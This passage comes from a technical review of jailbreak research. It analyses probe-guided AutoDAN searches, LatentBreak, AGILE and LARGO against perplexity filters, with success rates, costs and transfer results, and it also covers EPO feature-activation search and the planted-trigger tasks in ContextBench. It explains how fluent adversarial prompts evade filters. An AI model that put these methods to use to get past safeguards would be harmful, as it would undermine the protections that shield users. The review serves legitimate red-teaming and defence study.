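iterations, or 3.6 times as many. Collu and colleagues give the saving at block 10 as 60 to 72%. The lower figure seems to come from a copying error, because the main results list 7.05 seconds for the MLP probes at both block 10 and block 29. The appendix gives 4.33 seconds for block 10, which would be a saving of 75%.

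The appendix also reports how many iterations each attack needed and how long it took in total. The last column below is the average time per request, including failures, divided by the success rate.

| Score on Qwen-3.6-27B | Search time per iteration | Iterations per request | Total time per request | Total time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 17.44 s | 19.6 | 868 s | 975 s |
| Block 1, linear | 1.47 s | 42.0 | 1,176 s | 3,676 s |
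| Block 10, linear | 4.79 s | 23.3 | 754 s | 920 s |
| Block 10, MLP | 4.33 s | 24.4 | 770 s | 975 s |
| Block 29, MLP | 7.05 s | 24.5 | 837 s | 1,020 s |
| Block 32, linear | 8.18 s | 28.6 | 1,000 s | 1,370 s |

The saving almost disappears when measured as time per success. The linear probe at block 10 took 6% less time than AutoDAN, and the MLP probe at the same block took the same time. Times varied so much between requests (AutoDAN's standard deviation was 722 seconds) that Collu and colleagues don't consider even the difference in total time statistically significant. They present the method as a comparable alternative to AutoDAN rather than a faster one.

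AutoDAN's 19.6 iterations included 342 seconds of searching, which leaves 526 of the 868 seconds, or about 27 seconds per iteration, for everything else. The block-10 probes also left 27 or 28 seconds per iteration. Most of this time probably goes to generating and judging a reply, which the probe doesn't speed up. A complete iteration therefore took about 44 seconds with AutoDAN and 32 with the linear probe at block 10. That allowed 81 or 111 iterations per hour, compared with 206 or 752 if only search time is counted. An attacker could keep more of the probe's speedup by running several search steps between replies, but might continue searching after finding a prompt that already worked.

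Averaging time over only the successful attacks would be misleading. The MLP probe at block 1 had the lowest such average on this model, 527 seconds, but only because it failed on 72% of requests, which would have taken longer.

On the smaller models, AutoDAN's search already took little of the total time. On Llama, it took 0.69 of about 5.5 seconds per iteration, so a score that took no time to compute would have saved at most an eighth of the total. Only Qwen3Guard showed a clear reduction in time. Searches with block-1 probes took about 85 seconds per request, compared with 139 for AutoDAN, mostly because the probe searches needed fewer iterations.

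### Searching in the wrong direction

Collu and colleagues also reversed the selection rule, using the same probes but selecting the candidates with the highest predicted chance of refusal. If the probes were guiding the search to success, this change should have made it fail.

| Model and block | Probe | Search away from refusal | Search towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, block 1 | Linear | 96% | 96% |
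| Llama, block 1 | MLP | 96% | 95% |
| Llama, block 10 | Linear | 96% | 96% |
| Llama, block 11 | MLP | 94% | 96% |
| Llama, block 14 | Linear | 92% | 99% |
| Llama, block 14 | MLP | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard, block 1 | Linear | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3Guard, block 1 | MLP | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen3Guard, block 17 | Linear | 87% | 89% |
| Qwen3Guard, block 17 | MLP | 82% | 89% |

The average success rates are almost identical, at 94.8% forwards and 95.3% backwards on Llama, and 89.5% and 89.8% on Qwen3Guard. The three largest differences are seven points each, and two of them favour the backwards search. The attack's success on these models therefore did not come from the probe, and the high success rates in the first two rows of the results table are not evidence for representation-guided search.

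Something else must have raised Llama's success rate from 34% with the template alone to about 95%. Collu and colleagues attribute much of the increase to word substitution and the genetic procedure. Repetition probably matters too, since the search can try a new wording at every iteration and needs only one to work. If each rewording had a 4% chance of working, 50 independent tries would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, regardless of the order in which a score ranked them.

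The original AutoDAN experiments fit this account. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Liu and colleagues measured a 27% success rate on a phrase check when the search started from a plain instruction. The rate rose to 42% when it started from a handwritten template, to 56% when a language model rewrote the candidates, and to 61% with the word-level step. Those tests added parts of the search one at a time but kept the same score throughout, so they don't measure how much the score contributed. Collu and colleagues didn't reverse AutoDAN's own score either, and it may matter just as little on small models. If so, matching AutoDAN on those models is an easy test to pass.

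They did not run the reversed search on Qwen-3.6-27B, where it would have been most informative, because they had to rent hardware for that model and couldn't afford the full set of experiments. The evidence that the probe helps on this model is that the same genetic search succeeded about 30% of the time with a block-1 probe and 80% with a block-10 probe. The choice of score clearly affects the outcome, but this comparison doesn't include an unguided search. The block-10 probe may have helped, or the block-1 probe may have steered the search towards bad candidates that random selection would have avoided. Reversing the block-10 probe, or replacing it with random scores, would distinguish these explanations.

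### How the prompts did on the other models

Collu and colleagues then tried each optimised prompt on the two models it wasn't optimised on. In each pair of figures, the first is again for the linear probe.

| Optimised on | Score | Tested on Llama-3.2-3B | Tested on Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Tested on Qwen-3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (template alone) | None | 34% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AutoDAN | – | 34% | 15% |
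| | Block 1 | – | 42%, 49% | 30%, 24% |
| | Block 2 | – | 24%, 17% | 11%, 11% |
| | Block 10 or 11 | – | 17%, 31% | 10%, 9% |
| | Block 14 | – | 17%, 24% | 14%, 7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | AutoDAN | 61% | – | 15% |
| | Block 1 | 48%, 41% | – | 10%, 19% |
| | Block 2 | 73%, 75% | – | 37%, 34% |
| | Block 10 | 81%, 76% | – | 36%, 36% |
| | Block 17 | 55%, 74% | – | 20%, 38% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | AutoDAN | 66% | 27% | – |
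| | Block 1 | 32%, 43% | 5%, 4% | – |
| | Block 10 | 74%, 72% | 50%, 49% | – |
| | Block 32 or 29 | 59%, 48% | 29%, 21% | – |

Probes showed their clearest advantage when prompts were optimised on Qwen-3.6-27B with a block-10 probe. These prompts worked on half of the requests to Qwen3Guard, compared with 27% for AutoDAN's. Both probe types gave nearly the same figure, so the result is less likely to be due to a lucky run. On Llama the advantage was smaller, and the template alone accounts for 34 percentage points of the success rate.

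Collu and colleagues suggest that activations in the middle of a model are less specific to that model than later ones. The Llama rows don't fit this explanation well, because the block-1 probes transferred best there and the deeper ones mostly did worse than AutoDAN. The differences between blocks on Qwen3Guard are also puzzling, since the reversed search succeeded as often as the forward one there. It would help to test prompts from the reversed runs for transfer. If they transferred equally well, the probe wouldn't explain the transfer either.

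### Why the most accurate probe was not the best guide

Collu and colleagues first planned to pick the block where the probe was most accurate. In the first half of Qwen-3.6-27B, the linear probe was most accurate at block 32 (99.5%). The linear probe at block 10 was 96.7% accurate, but searches using it succeeded more often (82% against 73%) and produced prompts that transferred better to both other models. The difference in success is small enough to be chance, but the extra accuracy didn't help. Accuracy was also a poor way to choose between blocks because every linear probe from block 15 to block 64 scored above 98%.

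Part of the reason may be that the accuracy test and the search pose different problems. In the test, the probe separates requests for forbidden things from ordinary requests. In the search, every candidate contains the same request and only the template around it varies, so the probe has to rank variants of the template, although it was trained on requests without templates. At block 1, where attention has moved information between tokens only once, a probe may be detecting little more than which words the prompt contains. That is enough for 88% accuracy on the test but not for judging whether a change to the template makes the model more likely to comply.

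The size of the differences in score matters as well as their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a related result for reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores a language model's outputs during training. Accuracy there means ranking pairs of outputs correctly. They showed that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

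$$\big(\mathrm{Var}[\text{reward}]\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is taken over outputs that the language model is likely to produce. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore teach more slowly than an inaccurate one if it gives nearly the same reward to everything it is likely to see.

The theorem doesn't cover genetic search, but AutoDAN's way of choosing parents has a similar weakness. A candidate whose score is better than another's by 3 is about 20 times as likely to become a parent, but one whose score is better by 0.1 is only 1.1 times as likely, which is close to choosing at random. AutoDAN partly avoids this weakness because it also carries over its best candidates unchanged, and it picks those by rank alone.

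A probe can also read information that has little effect on the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B into SAE features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer in 13 to 27% of cases, depending on the number removed. Removing features that were only on the probe's list changed it in 6% of cases, and removing random features changed it in 1%.

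If refusal probes are similar to the one Tiwari and colleagues studied, a search could lower the probe's score mostly through features that the model hardly uses when it decides whether to refuse. This explanation is possible but not established, because they studied one probe on a different behaviour, and the gap was smaller on statements they hadn't used for the rankings (12.2% against 8.5%).

The best layer for detecting a behaviour may also differ from the best layer for changing it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes. They found that a direction can steer the model best at a much earlier layer than the one where it best detects the behaviour. The advantage of block 10 over block 32 resembles this result, although Bajwa and Poesio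 edited activations directly and did not study refusal.

None of these explanations gives a rule for choosing a block in advance, and Collu and colleagues tried only three of the 64 blocks with each type of probe on the large model. The reversed search could be a more direct test of a block than the probe's accuracy. If the probe at that block guides the search, the reversed search should succeed less often.

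## Fluent prompts through guided word substitution

GCG and SSR mostly find suffixes that look like gibberish, so a simple filter can catch them. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a language model suggest every word substitution and using the target model's activations only to choose among the suggestions. Its prompts passed a perplexity filter that stopped most rival attacks. However, nobody had adapted the rival attacks to evade the filter, and no experiment tested the same substitutions without guidance from the activations.

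### Why searches produce garbled text

Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $10^{47}$ suffixes, and hardly any are sentences. A search like GCG's, whose loss ignores fluency, will therefore almost always produce suffixes that don't read like ordinary language. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) gives the same explanation, that nothing constrains which tokens may follow which.

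The garbling also occurs without harmful intent. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), prompts optimised for harmless tasks often came out unintelligible. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), a search for a suffix that would make a model safer produced strange tokens and excessive punctuation.

An obvious remedy is to add a perplexity term to the loss:

$$\mathcal L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{ppl}}$$

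*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* describes a test of this with GCG. With a small weight $\alpha$, nearly every suffix passed a filter on the prompt's average perplexity, but only about 20% passed a filter that checked the prompt in chunks. Larger weights made the attack ineffective. Fluency penalties can also hurt harmless searches. They made the prompts in *Prompts have evil twins* less faithful to the originals, and they hindered Cardoso and colleagues' search for text that activates an SAE feature.

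Controlling the candidates works better. In *The Safety Operator*, the search produced readable prompts when it started from a human-written sentence and favoured tokens to which the model assigned high probability. LatentBreak goes further by taking all its candidates from a language model.

### A filter for local spikes

Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short burst of nonsense in a long stretch of fluent text. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, for example, places a suffix of about 25 tokens in a handwritten template of about 500. Mura and colleagues therefore slide a window of $W$ tokens along the prompt, one token at a time, and record the highest perplexity in any window:

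$$\mathrm{MaxPPL}_W(x) = \max_t\ \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1}\log p(x_{t+i}\mid x_{1:t+i-1})\Big)$$

Suppose a cat walks across the keyboard while someone types a lemon cake recipe, leaving five tokens of nonsense in the middle of 95 ordinary ones. The scoring model gives each ordinary token a probability of one in ten and each nonsense token one in 100,000. The average perplexity of the whole text, and the perplexity of a ten-token window that contains all the nonsense, are

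$$10^{(95\times 1 + 5\times 5)/100} = 10^{1.2} \approx 16, \qquad 10^{(5\times 1 + 5\times 5)/10} = 10^{3} = 1000$$

Without the cat, both figures would be 10. The average barely changes, while the window's perplexity rises a hundredfold.

Sliding the window matters because the fixed chunks used in *Baseline Defenses* can split the nonsense. If three of the five nonsense tokens fall in one chunk and two in the next, the chunks have perplexities of only about 158 and 63.

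Mura and colleagues used windows of ten tokens and set the threshold so that 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts exceeded it. The threshold therefore depends on about three of the most surprising prompts in that set, and the rate of false alarms could be much higher on other kinds of text. The chunked filter in *Baseline Defenses* flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions. Boreiko and colleagues' filter rejected 0.3% of test requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German, and 69% in Finnish.

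### How LatentBreak chooses words

The searcher first runs the target model on 128 harmless instructions and averages the activations at one layer, which gives a point $\mu$. The search then goes through the request word by word. For each word, GPT-4o-mini suggests replacements that fit the sentence, and the search tries them in turn. It keeps a replacement that meets two conditions:

$$\lVert h(x') - \mu\rVert < d^{*} \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{intent}}(x_0,\, x') = \text{yes}$$

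Here $x'$ is the edited request, $x_0$ is the original, and $d^{*}$ is the smallest distance reached so far. $J_{\text{intent}}$ is also GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge whether the two requests have the same purpose. After each pass through the words, the target answers the current version of the request and a classifier judge checks the reply. If the attack fails, the search makes another pass, up to a limit of 30.

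In the lemon cake example, suppose the harmless prompts average out at $\mu = (1, 1)$. The request "How do I bake a lemon cake?" has the activation (3, 4), at a distance of about 3.6. The searcher considers three swaps:

| Swap | Activation | Distance from μ | Same purpose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bake" to "prepare" | (2.5, 3) | 2.5 | yes | keep |
| "cake" to "gateau" | (3.4, 4.2) | 4.0 | yes | reject |
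| "lemon" to "chocolate" | (1.6, 1.8) | 1.0 | no | reject |

The last swap comes closest to the harmless prompts, but only because it changes the request to a different cake. SSR has no check of this kind, which is one reason its suffixes could change the subject of a request.

LatentBreak's fluency comes entirely from the suggestions, since neither of the two conditions measures perplexity. The quality of the suggestions also affects success. In a test on 50 requests, replacing GPT-4o-mini with ModernBERT, a smaller model that fills in blanks, reduced success on Vicuna-13B from 72% to 48%. Success also fell on five other models but rose on Gemma-7B, from 54% to 60%.

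The search needs activations but no gradients or target string. Stopping the forward pass early would save little time on most models, because their most effective layer was at or near the end. In Vicuna-13B, though, layer 11 of 40 worked best.

### Success before and after the filter

Mura and colleagues tested 159 HarmBench requests and scored the replies with the HarmBench classifier. Each cell below gives the success rate before and after the sliding-window filter.

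| Model | Plain request | LatentBreak | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 34.0%, 34.0% | 74.8%, 66.7% | 66.0%, 18.9% | 70.0%, 14.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 43.4%, 42.8% | 87.4%, 83.6% | 56.6%, 18.9% | 69.8%, 20.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0%, 0.0% | 10.7%, 8.2% | 6.9%, 3.1% | 5.0%, 1.9% |
| R2D2 | 1.2%, 1.3% | 22.0%, 20.7% | 57.2%, 20.7% | 78.6%, 18.8% |

The filter blocks few of LatentBreak's successful attacks on any of these models, but more than half of those by PAIR and TAP. LatentBreak compares least favourably on R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks that an automated search kept generating during training. Without the filter, TAP broke R2D2 more than three times as often as LatentBreak did, and with the filter all three methods succeeded about equally often.

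Vicuna-13B complies with 34% of the plain requests and Qwen-7B with 43%, so a large part of LatentBreak's success on these models requires no attack. After filtering, PAIR and TAP succeed less often than the plain requests, so an attacker who knew about the filter could have done better by sending the request unchanged.

The competing white-box attacks did even worse against the filter. On Vicuna-13B, it cut GCG's success rate from 89.9% to zero, AutoDAN's from 89.3% to zero, and random search's from 84.9% to 3.1%. Without the filter, all three succeeded more often than LatentBreak. The gap was larger on Llama-3-8B, where random search succeeded on 91.2% of requests and LatentBreak on 28.3%.

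LatentBreak was weak against well-defended models. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it succeeded on 10.7% of requests before the filter and 9.4% (15 of 159) after it. The other white-box methods all scored zero on that model even without a filter, but Mura and colleagues report no PAIR or TAP results for it. Some of LatentBreak's figures are also uncertain. For two models, the appendix gives averages over three runs that are well below the main results, with 19.5% rather than 28.3% on Llama-3-8B and 49.1% rather than 61.6% on Phi-3-mini.

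### Length and the choice of scoring model

LatentBreak's prompts are barely longer than the original requests. On Vicuna-13B, the original requests averaged 19.9 tokens and LatentBreak's versions averaged 21.1, compared with 41 for GCG, 124 for PAIR, 149 for TAP and 951 for AutoDAN.

The filter rejects a prompt if any ten-token window exceeds the threshold, so a long prompt has many more chances to fail even if it is just as fluent. A 21-token prompt contains 12 of these windows, and a 124-token prompt contains 115. Part of LatentBreak's advantage may therefore come from its short prompts rather than more natural wording.

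A filter on average perplexity favours long prompts instead. When Mura and colleagues averaged perplexity over the whole prompt, AutoDAN's success rate on Mistral-7B stayed at 94.3%, while LatentBreak's fell from 75.5% to 64.8%. On Gemma-7B, this filter blocked every successful LatentBreak prompt and none of AutoDAN's.

The results also depend on which model computes the perplexity. Mura and colleagues compared 13 scoring models and picked the one that caught the most attacks, a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training known as circuit breakers. AutoDAN succeeded 25.9% of the time on average across target models with the ordinary Llama-3-8B, but never with the circuit-breaker version. LatentBreak's average success rate was about 38% with either.

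The circuit-breaker version seems to assign high perplexity to more than garbled text. In one example, it gave a mostly ordinary English AutoDAN prompt a maximum perplexity about four times that of a GCG suffix. Circuit-breaker training disrupts a model's activations when it begins to produce harmful output, so the model might also assign low probability to typical jailbreak wording. Nobody has tested this explanation. Mura and colleagues report results for PAIR and TAP with this scoring model only, so the steep losses for these two attacks may not carry over to other filters.

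Two other studies suggest that they don't always. On Vicuna-13B, adapting PAIR to the filter of Boreiko and colleagues lowered its success rate only from 19% to 17%. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), TAP's prompt injections against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 99.8% of the time despite a perplexity filter, but a version adapted to the filter succeeded only 62.4% of the time. Adapting an attack can therefore make it less successful when the filter wasn't stopping it in the first place.

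Mura and colleagues did not adapt PAIR or TAP to the filter. They took the results for both from the HarmBench project, which had run the attacks without a filter. LatentBreak didn't optimise for the filter either, but its designers chose word substitution to get past such filters. A fairer test would at least let PAIR and TAP discard prompts that fail the filter and try again, and perhaps ask the attacker model for short prompts.

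### Does the internal signal do the work?

Mura and colleagues compared their signal with the one GCG uses, the probability of a chosen affirmative reply. Their variant, LogitBreak, uses the same suggestions and the same check on meaning, but keeps a swap when it raises that probability. They ran both versions on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Plain request | LogitBreak | LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
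| Gemma-7B | 6% | 8% | 54% |
| Qwen-7B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0% | 10% | 54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 24% | 30% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 14% | 24% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 16% |

Comparing LatentBreak with LogitBreak is cleaner than comparing SSR with nanoGCG, because LatentBreak and LogitBreak differ only in their score. The gaps are also much larger than those in Akar's refusal experiment. Mura and colleagues did give LatentBreak an extra advantage by choosing its layer for each model partly by its success on 50 AdvBench requests, while LogitBreak had no equivalent setting to tune. This tuning is unlikely to explain the 46-point difference on Gemma-7B.

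The missing control is a search that keeps any meaning-preserving word swap, regardless of its effect on the activations. On small models, Collu and colleagues' reversed searches succeeded as often as the forward ones. LatentBreak also makes repeated attempts, with a new reply after every pass.

LogitBreak partly fills the gap, since it had the same number of passes and still did badly. But it may have accepted fewer swaps. If few suggestions raise the probability of the target reply, LogitBreak would keep sending nearly the same prompt, while LatentBreak would try many different wordings. The number of accepted swaps would help settle this, but Mura and colleagues don't report it. Their experiment is good evidence that distance from harmless prompts is a better guide to word swaps than the probability of a target reply, but it doesn't measure how much better that distance is than no guide.

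The stopping rule also favours LatentBreak over PAIR and TAP. LatentBreak stops when the HarmBench classifier accepts a reply, and the same classifier gives the final score, so a single wrongly accepted reply counts as a success. PAIR and TAP used a different judge during the search, so they could stop on a prompt that the HarmBench classifier later rejected. When Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand, they found that the classifier had wrongly accepted 4% of the failures and missed 18% of the successes.

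### Drift in meaning

The check on meaning is lenient because GPT-4o-mini is instructed to reject an edit only if the goal or topic is clearly different. It always compares the edited request with the original, which should stop small changes from adding up, but a series of near-synonyms can still remove what made the request harmful.

One of the paper's examples of success shows this. The original request asks how to forge a certain kind of document, and the edited one asks how to compose it. The target model describes in general terms what a legitimate document of that kind contains. The HarmBench classifier receives the original request along with the reply, so it should catch some cases like this, but Mura and colleagues did not have people check the results.

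Several of the printed prompts are also awkward, and at least one is ungrammatical. As with Akar's rewritten suffixes, no one asked readers to rate them. A prompt passes the filter if every ten-token window has low perplexity, but a person might still notice something odd.

### Local editing after a rewrite

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks*, combine word substitution with a much freer rewrite. In their method, AGILE, a language model first invents a harmless-looking conversation and rephrases the request to fit its style. The search then replaces individual words with synonyms, guided by a small neural network that reads the target's last-layer activation and predicts refusal. If $z_{\text{ref}}$ and $z_{\text{acc}}$ are the network's scores for refusal and acceptance, the search picks the synonym with the lowest

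$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,z_{\text{ref}} - z_{\text{acc}}}\big)$$

Finally, it inserts extra tokens that make the activation look harmless to a second classifier.

AGILE succeeded on 68.5% to 89.0% of 200 HarmBench requests, depending on which of six open models it attacked. A request counted as a success if any of its 25 candidate prompts worked. On Llama-3-8B, AGILE succeeded on 76.0% of requests, but the paper's per-prompt figures imply that only about 13.5% of the prompts worked.

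Most of AGILE's success came from the rewrite, which doesn't use the target's activations. The guided edits added less. When Wang and colleagues chose the edit positions at random instead of by the target's attention, success fell by 0 to 6.5 percentage points. They did not test random choices of synonym, so AGILE lacks the same control as LatentBreak.

A perplexity filter lowered AGILE's success rate on Llama-3-8B only from 76.0% to 73.0%, but the filter used average perplexity over the whole prompt. The extra tokens come from a random sample of the vocabulary and needn't fit the sentence, so they could cause a local spike in perplexity that a sliding window would detect. The edits can also change the request's meaning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the request sometimes becomes too vague to elicit the information originally wanted, and in one example with more edits than usual, the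 model replied with a whimsical story.

### Putting an optimised vector into words

Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, start from vectors instead of words. They append a sequence of adjustable vectors $z$ to the request and use gradient descent to find

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_z\ -\log p\big(\text{target reply} \mid \text{request},\, z\big)$$

LARGO uses GCG's loss without restricting the search to real tokens, so it is an output-guided search even though it works on vectors inside the model.

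Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest real one, which destroyed the effect. LARGO instead presents the soft tokens to the model as if they were a message and has the model summarise it. The summary becomes the suffix, and if it fails, LARGO converts it back into soft tokens and continues the search from there. The suffixes read like ordinary paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as office software or a late delivery.

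On 200 AdvBench requests, LARGO succeeded 42.0% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 51.0% on Llama-2-13B and 79.0% on Phi-3-mini, compared with 39.0%, 20.0% and 54.5% for GCG. An attack counted as successful if the reply passed a phrase check and contained words from the request. Under a stricter judge based on GPT-4, which Li and colleagues used only for Llama-2-7B, LARGO succeeded 28.0% of the time and GCG 25.5%, a difference of five requests.

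Li and colleagues also ran a control that LatentBreak and AGILE lack. They had the models turn random vectors into text. The resulting paragraphs were equally readable but had success rates of only 2.0%, 2.5% and 5.5%. An arbitrary distracting paragraph is therefore not enough, although Li and colleagues don't say whether the random vectors had as many attempts as the optimised ones.

LARGO's suffixes for Llama-2-7B had an average perplexity of about 65, compared with about 3,250 for GCG's. LARGO's suffixes were 200 tokens long, and when Li and colleagues cut them to 50 tokens, the attack's success rate fell from 42.0% to 13.0%. A filter that measures perplexity over a sliding window would therefore have far more places to find a spike in a LARGO suffix than in a LatentBreak prompt, but Li and colleagues did not test such a filter.

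## Finding text that activates a sparse autoencoder feature

SSR and LatentBreak aim at broad targets, such as the region of activations that harmless prompts produce. An SAE feature is a narrower target, ideally tied to one concept such as firearms or the number 1. Gradient-based searches can activate such features far more strongly than text written by a capable model without access to the activations. Very little work has tested whether a search aimed at an SAE feature can change what a model refuses.

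### From pictures to text

The task comes from research on image models. To learn what a unit responds to, researchers adjust the pixels of an input picture by gradient ascent to maximise the unit's activation, then look at the result. They call this feature visualisation, or "dreaming".

With language models, researchers more often run a large body of text through the model and read the passages that activate a unit most. This finds only patterns that occur in the text. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) instead searched for inputs that activate a neuron in the open model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". They found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to unusual combinations such as "ie for example".

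Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), extends GCG. It looks for a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the task score, such as the activation of a feature. $H$ is the cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the language model $m$ assigns to the next token. Its average over the prompt is the log of the perplexity, so it is low for fluent text. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search trades for fluency.

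Suppose a feature responds to citrus fruit, and the search has found three prompts. The last three columns give $L_\lambda$ for different weights.

| Prompt | Activation | Average cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sentence about a lemon | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 1 | **−5** |
| A clumsy list of citrus fruits | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | **2** | −8 |
| Fragments of fruit names and punctuation | 9 | 10 | **8.0** | −1 | −21 |

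Each weight favours a different prompt, and nobody knows in advance which weight will give a useful result, so EPO keeps several prompts, one for each weight. In every round it uses GCG's gradients to propose token swaps for all of them, pools the candidates, and keeps the best one for each weight. These prompts form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. For any prompt on the curve, the search has found no other that is both more fluent and more activating. With a single prompt and $\lambda = 0$, EPO is the same as GCG.

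In one test, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that didn't contain the word "dog" but made it the most likely next word. A fragment about animals that startle people, with a perplexity of 91, made "dog" about 2.6 times as likely as the runner-up. A jumble of words and code symbols, with a perplexity of about 18,800, made "dog" about 100 times as likely as the runner-up.

EPO's results depend heavily on the random starting prompt. In 60 runs on the "for example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Whether EPO beats searching existing text depends on how fluent the prompts must be. Thompson and colleagues used EPO to find prompts whose activations aligned with random directions in the model. EPO beat a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but the scan did slightly better when they kept only reasonably fluent prompts.

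The paper that introduced evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) left SAE features to later work. An Alignment Forum post, *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature*, applied EPO to some SAE features in GPT-2 Small and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. In GPT-2, EPO found prompts that activated features more than any of 24,576 text samples did. The samples contained only about three million tokens, so a larger scan might have found text that activated them more strongly.

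### The tasks in ContextBench

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, built a larger test with three kinds of task.

The first kind of task is to find fluent text that activates one of 205 SAE features as strongly as possible. The features come from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Graham and colleagues chose them to vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to a single token or to a whole passage.

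There are also 500 story-editing tasks, apparently made from 100 handwritten stories with five target words each. The searcher may rewrite one sentence to make the model predict the target word at the end of the story. In one story, Max tries a new mountain trail, checks the weather forecast and packs extra water, and the model predicts that he will reach the summit "triumphant". The target word is "injured". EPO changed the sentence so that Max checked the weather but chose unsuitable gear.

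The remaining tasks use ten models with planted triggers. Each model behaves normally until a certain kind of text appears in the prompt, then does something abnormal, such as giving wrong answers to science questions. The searcher knows the abnormal behaviour and has to find the trigger.

Only the SAE tasks use representation-guided search. In the other two kinds of task, the score is a difference between the logits of chosen output words, so GCG and EPO are guided by the model's output.

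Graham and colleagues added two methods to EPO. Both address a weakness of changing one token at a time. A good sentence may be several changes away, and every intermediate version may score worse.

- **EPO-Assist** periodically gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by score, and asks for fluent variations. The search then continues from the best of them. GPT-4o doesn't learn what the feature is.
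- **EPO-Inpainting** works out which tokens contribute most to the activation and holds the top quarter fixed, along with a random selection of the others. A diffusion language model called LLaDA then fills in the rest. It can use the text on both sides of a gap, whereas an ordinary language model sees only what comes before.

As in LatentBreak, much of the fluency comes from a language model's suggestions, but here gradient-based swaps resume after each rewrite and can make the text less fluent again.

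### Activating features

Graham and colleagues compared these methods with GCG, with the strongest examples from a stored collection of text, and with GPT-4o working alone. GPT-4o received those examples and a short description of the feature, but no activation scores for its own attempts. The activations below are averages, scaled so that 1 should equal the strongest stored example. The activations, and apparently the win rates, cover the 102 Gemma features.

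| Method | Average activation | Beats GPT-4o on | Beats plain EPO on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 98.6% of features | 60.0% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 98.7% | 57.0% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 97.3% | – |
| GCG | 2.11 | 82.1% | 6.3% |
| Stored examples | 0.85 | 81.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | – | 2.7% |

The gap between EPO and GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance. The two additions to EPO have a much smaller effect, and the 95% confidence interval for EPO-Inpainting's 60.0% is 50.5% to 69.6%.

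The win rates are more reliable than the averages. One stored example scored 35 on a scale where the strongest is supposed to score 1, so the scaling was wrong for at least one feature. Win rates avoid this problem because they compare two methods on the same feature, where both scores are divided by the same number.

GPT-4o did badly partly because its instructions were misleading. For one feature, it followed a description and examples that pointed to the wrong concept, while EPO's results showed that the feature responded mostly to the number 1. Another feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past. In these cases, reading the activations gave information that the text alone didn't. A fairer test of whether gradients help would let GPT-4o see its scores and try again, as the attacker model in PAIR does.

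The size of the lead also depends on what the search maximises. The table uses the highest activation at any single token. When Graham and colleagues used the average over the whole text instead, EPO beat GPT-4o on 75.5% of features and EPO-Inpainting on 61.8%. With the average, EPO-Inpainting beat the stored examples only half the time.

### How fluent the text was

All the figures in the table come from text with an average cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes repetitive text. The upper limit is generous, since a cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100. Thompson and colleagues treated only values below 6 as normal for short passages. Even the GCG suffixes in the LARGO experiments would have fallen within ContextBench's range on average if the same model had scored them.

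The filter removed 351 of GPT-4o's 612 texts, probably because they were too predictable rather than too garbled. Without the filter, GPT-4o's average activation was 0.68 instead of 0.45, still far below EPO's.

To check that cross-entropy measures fluency, Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate 80 sentences from the story tasks. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy. This supports the ordering of the methods but doesn't mean that everything below the upper limit reads well.

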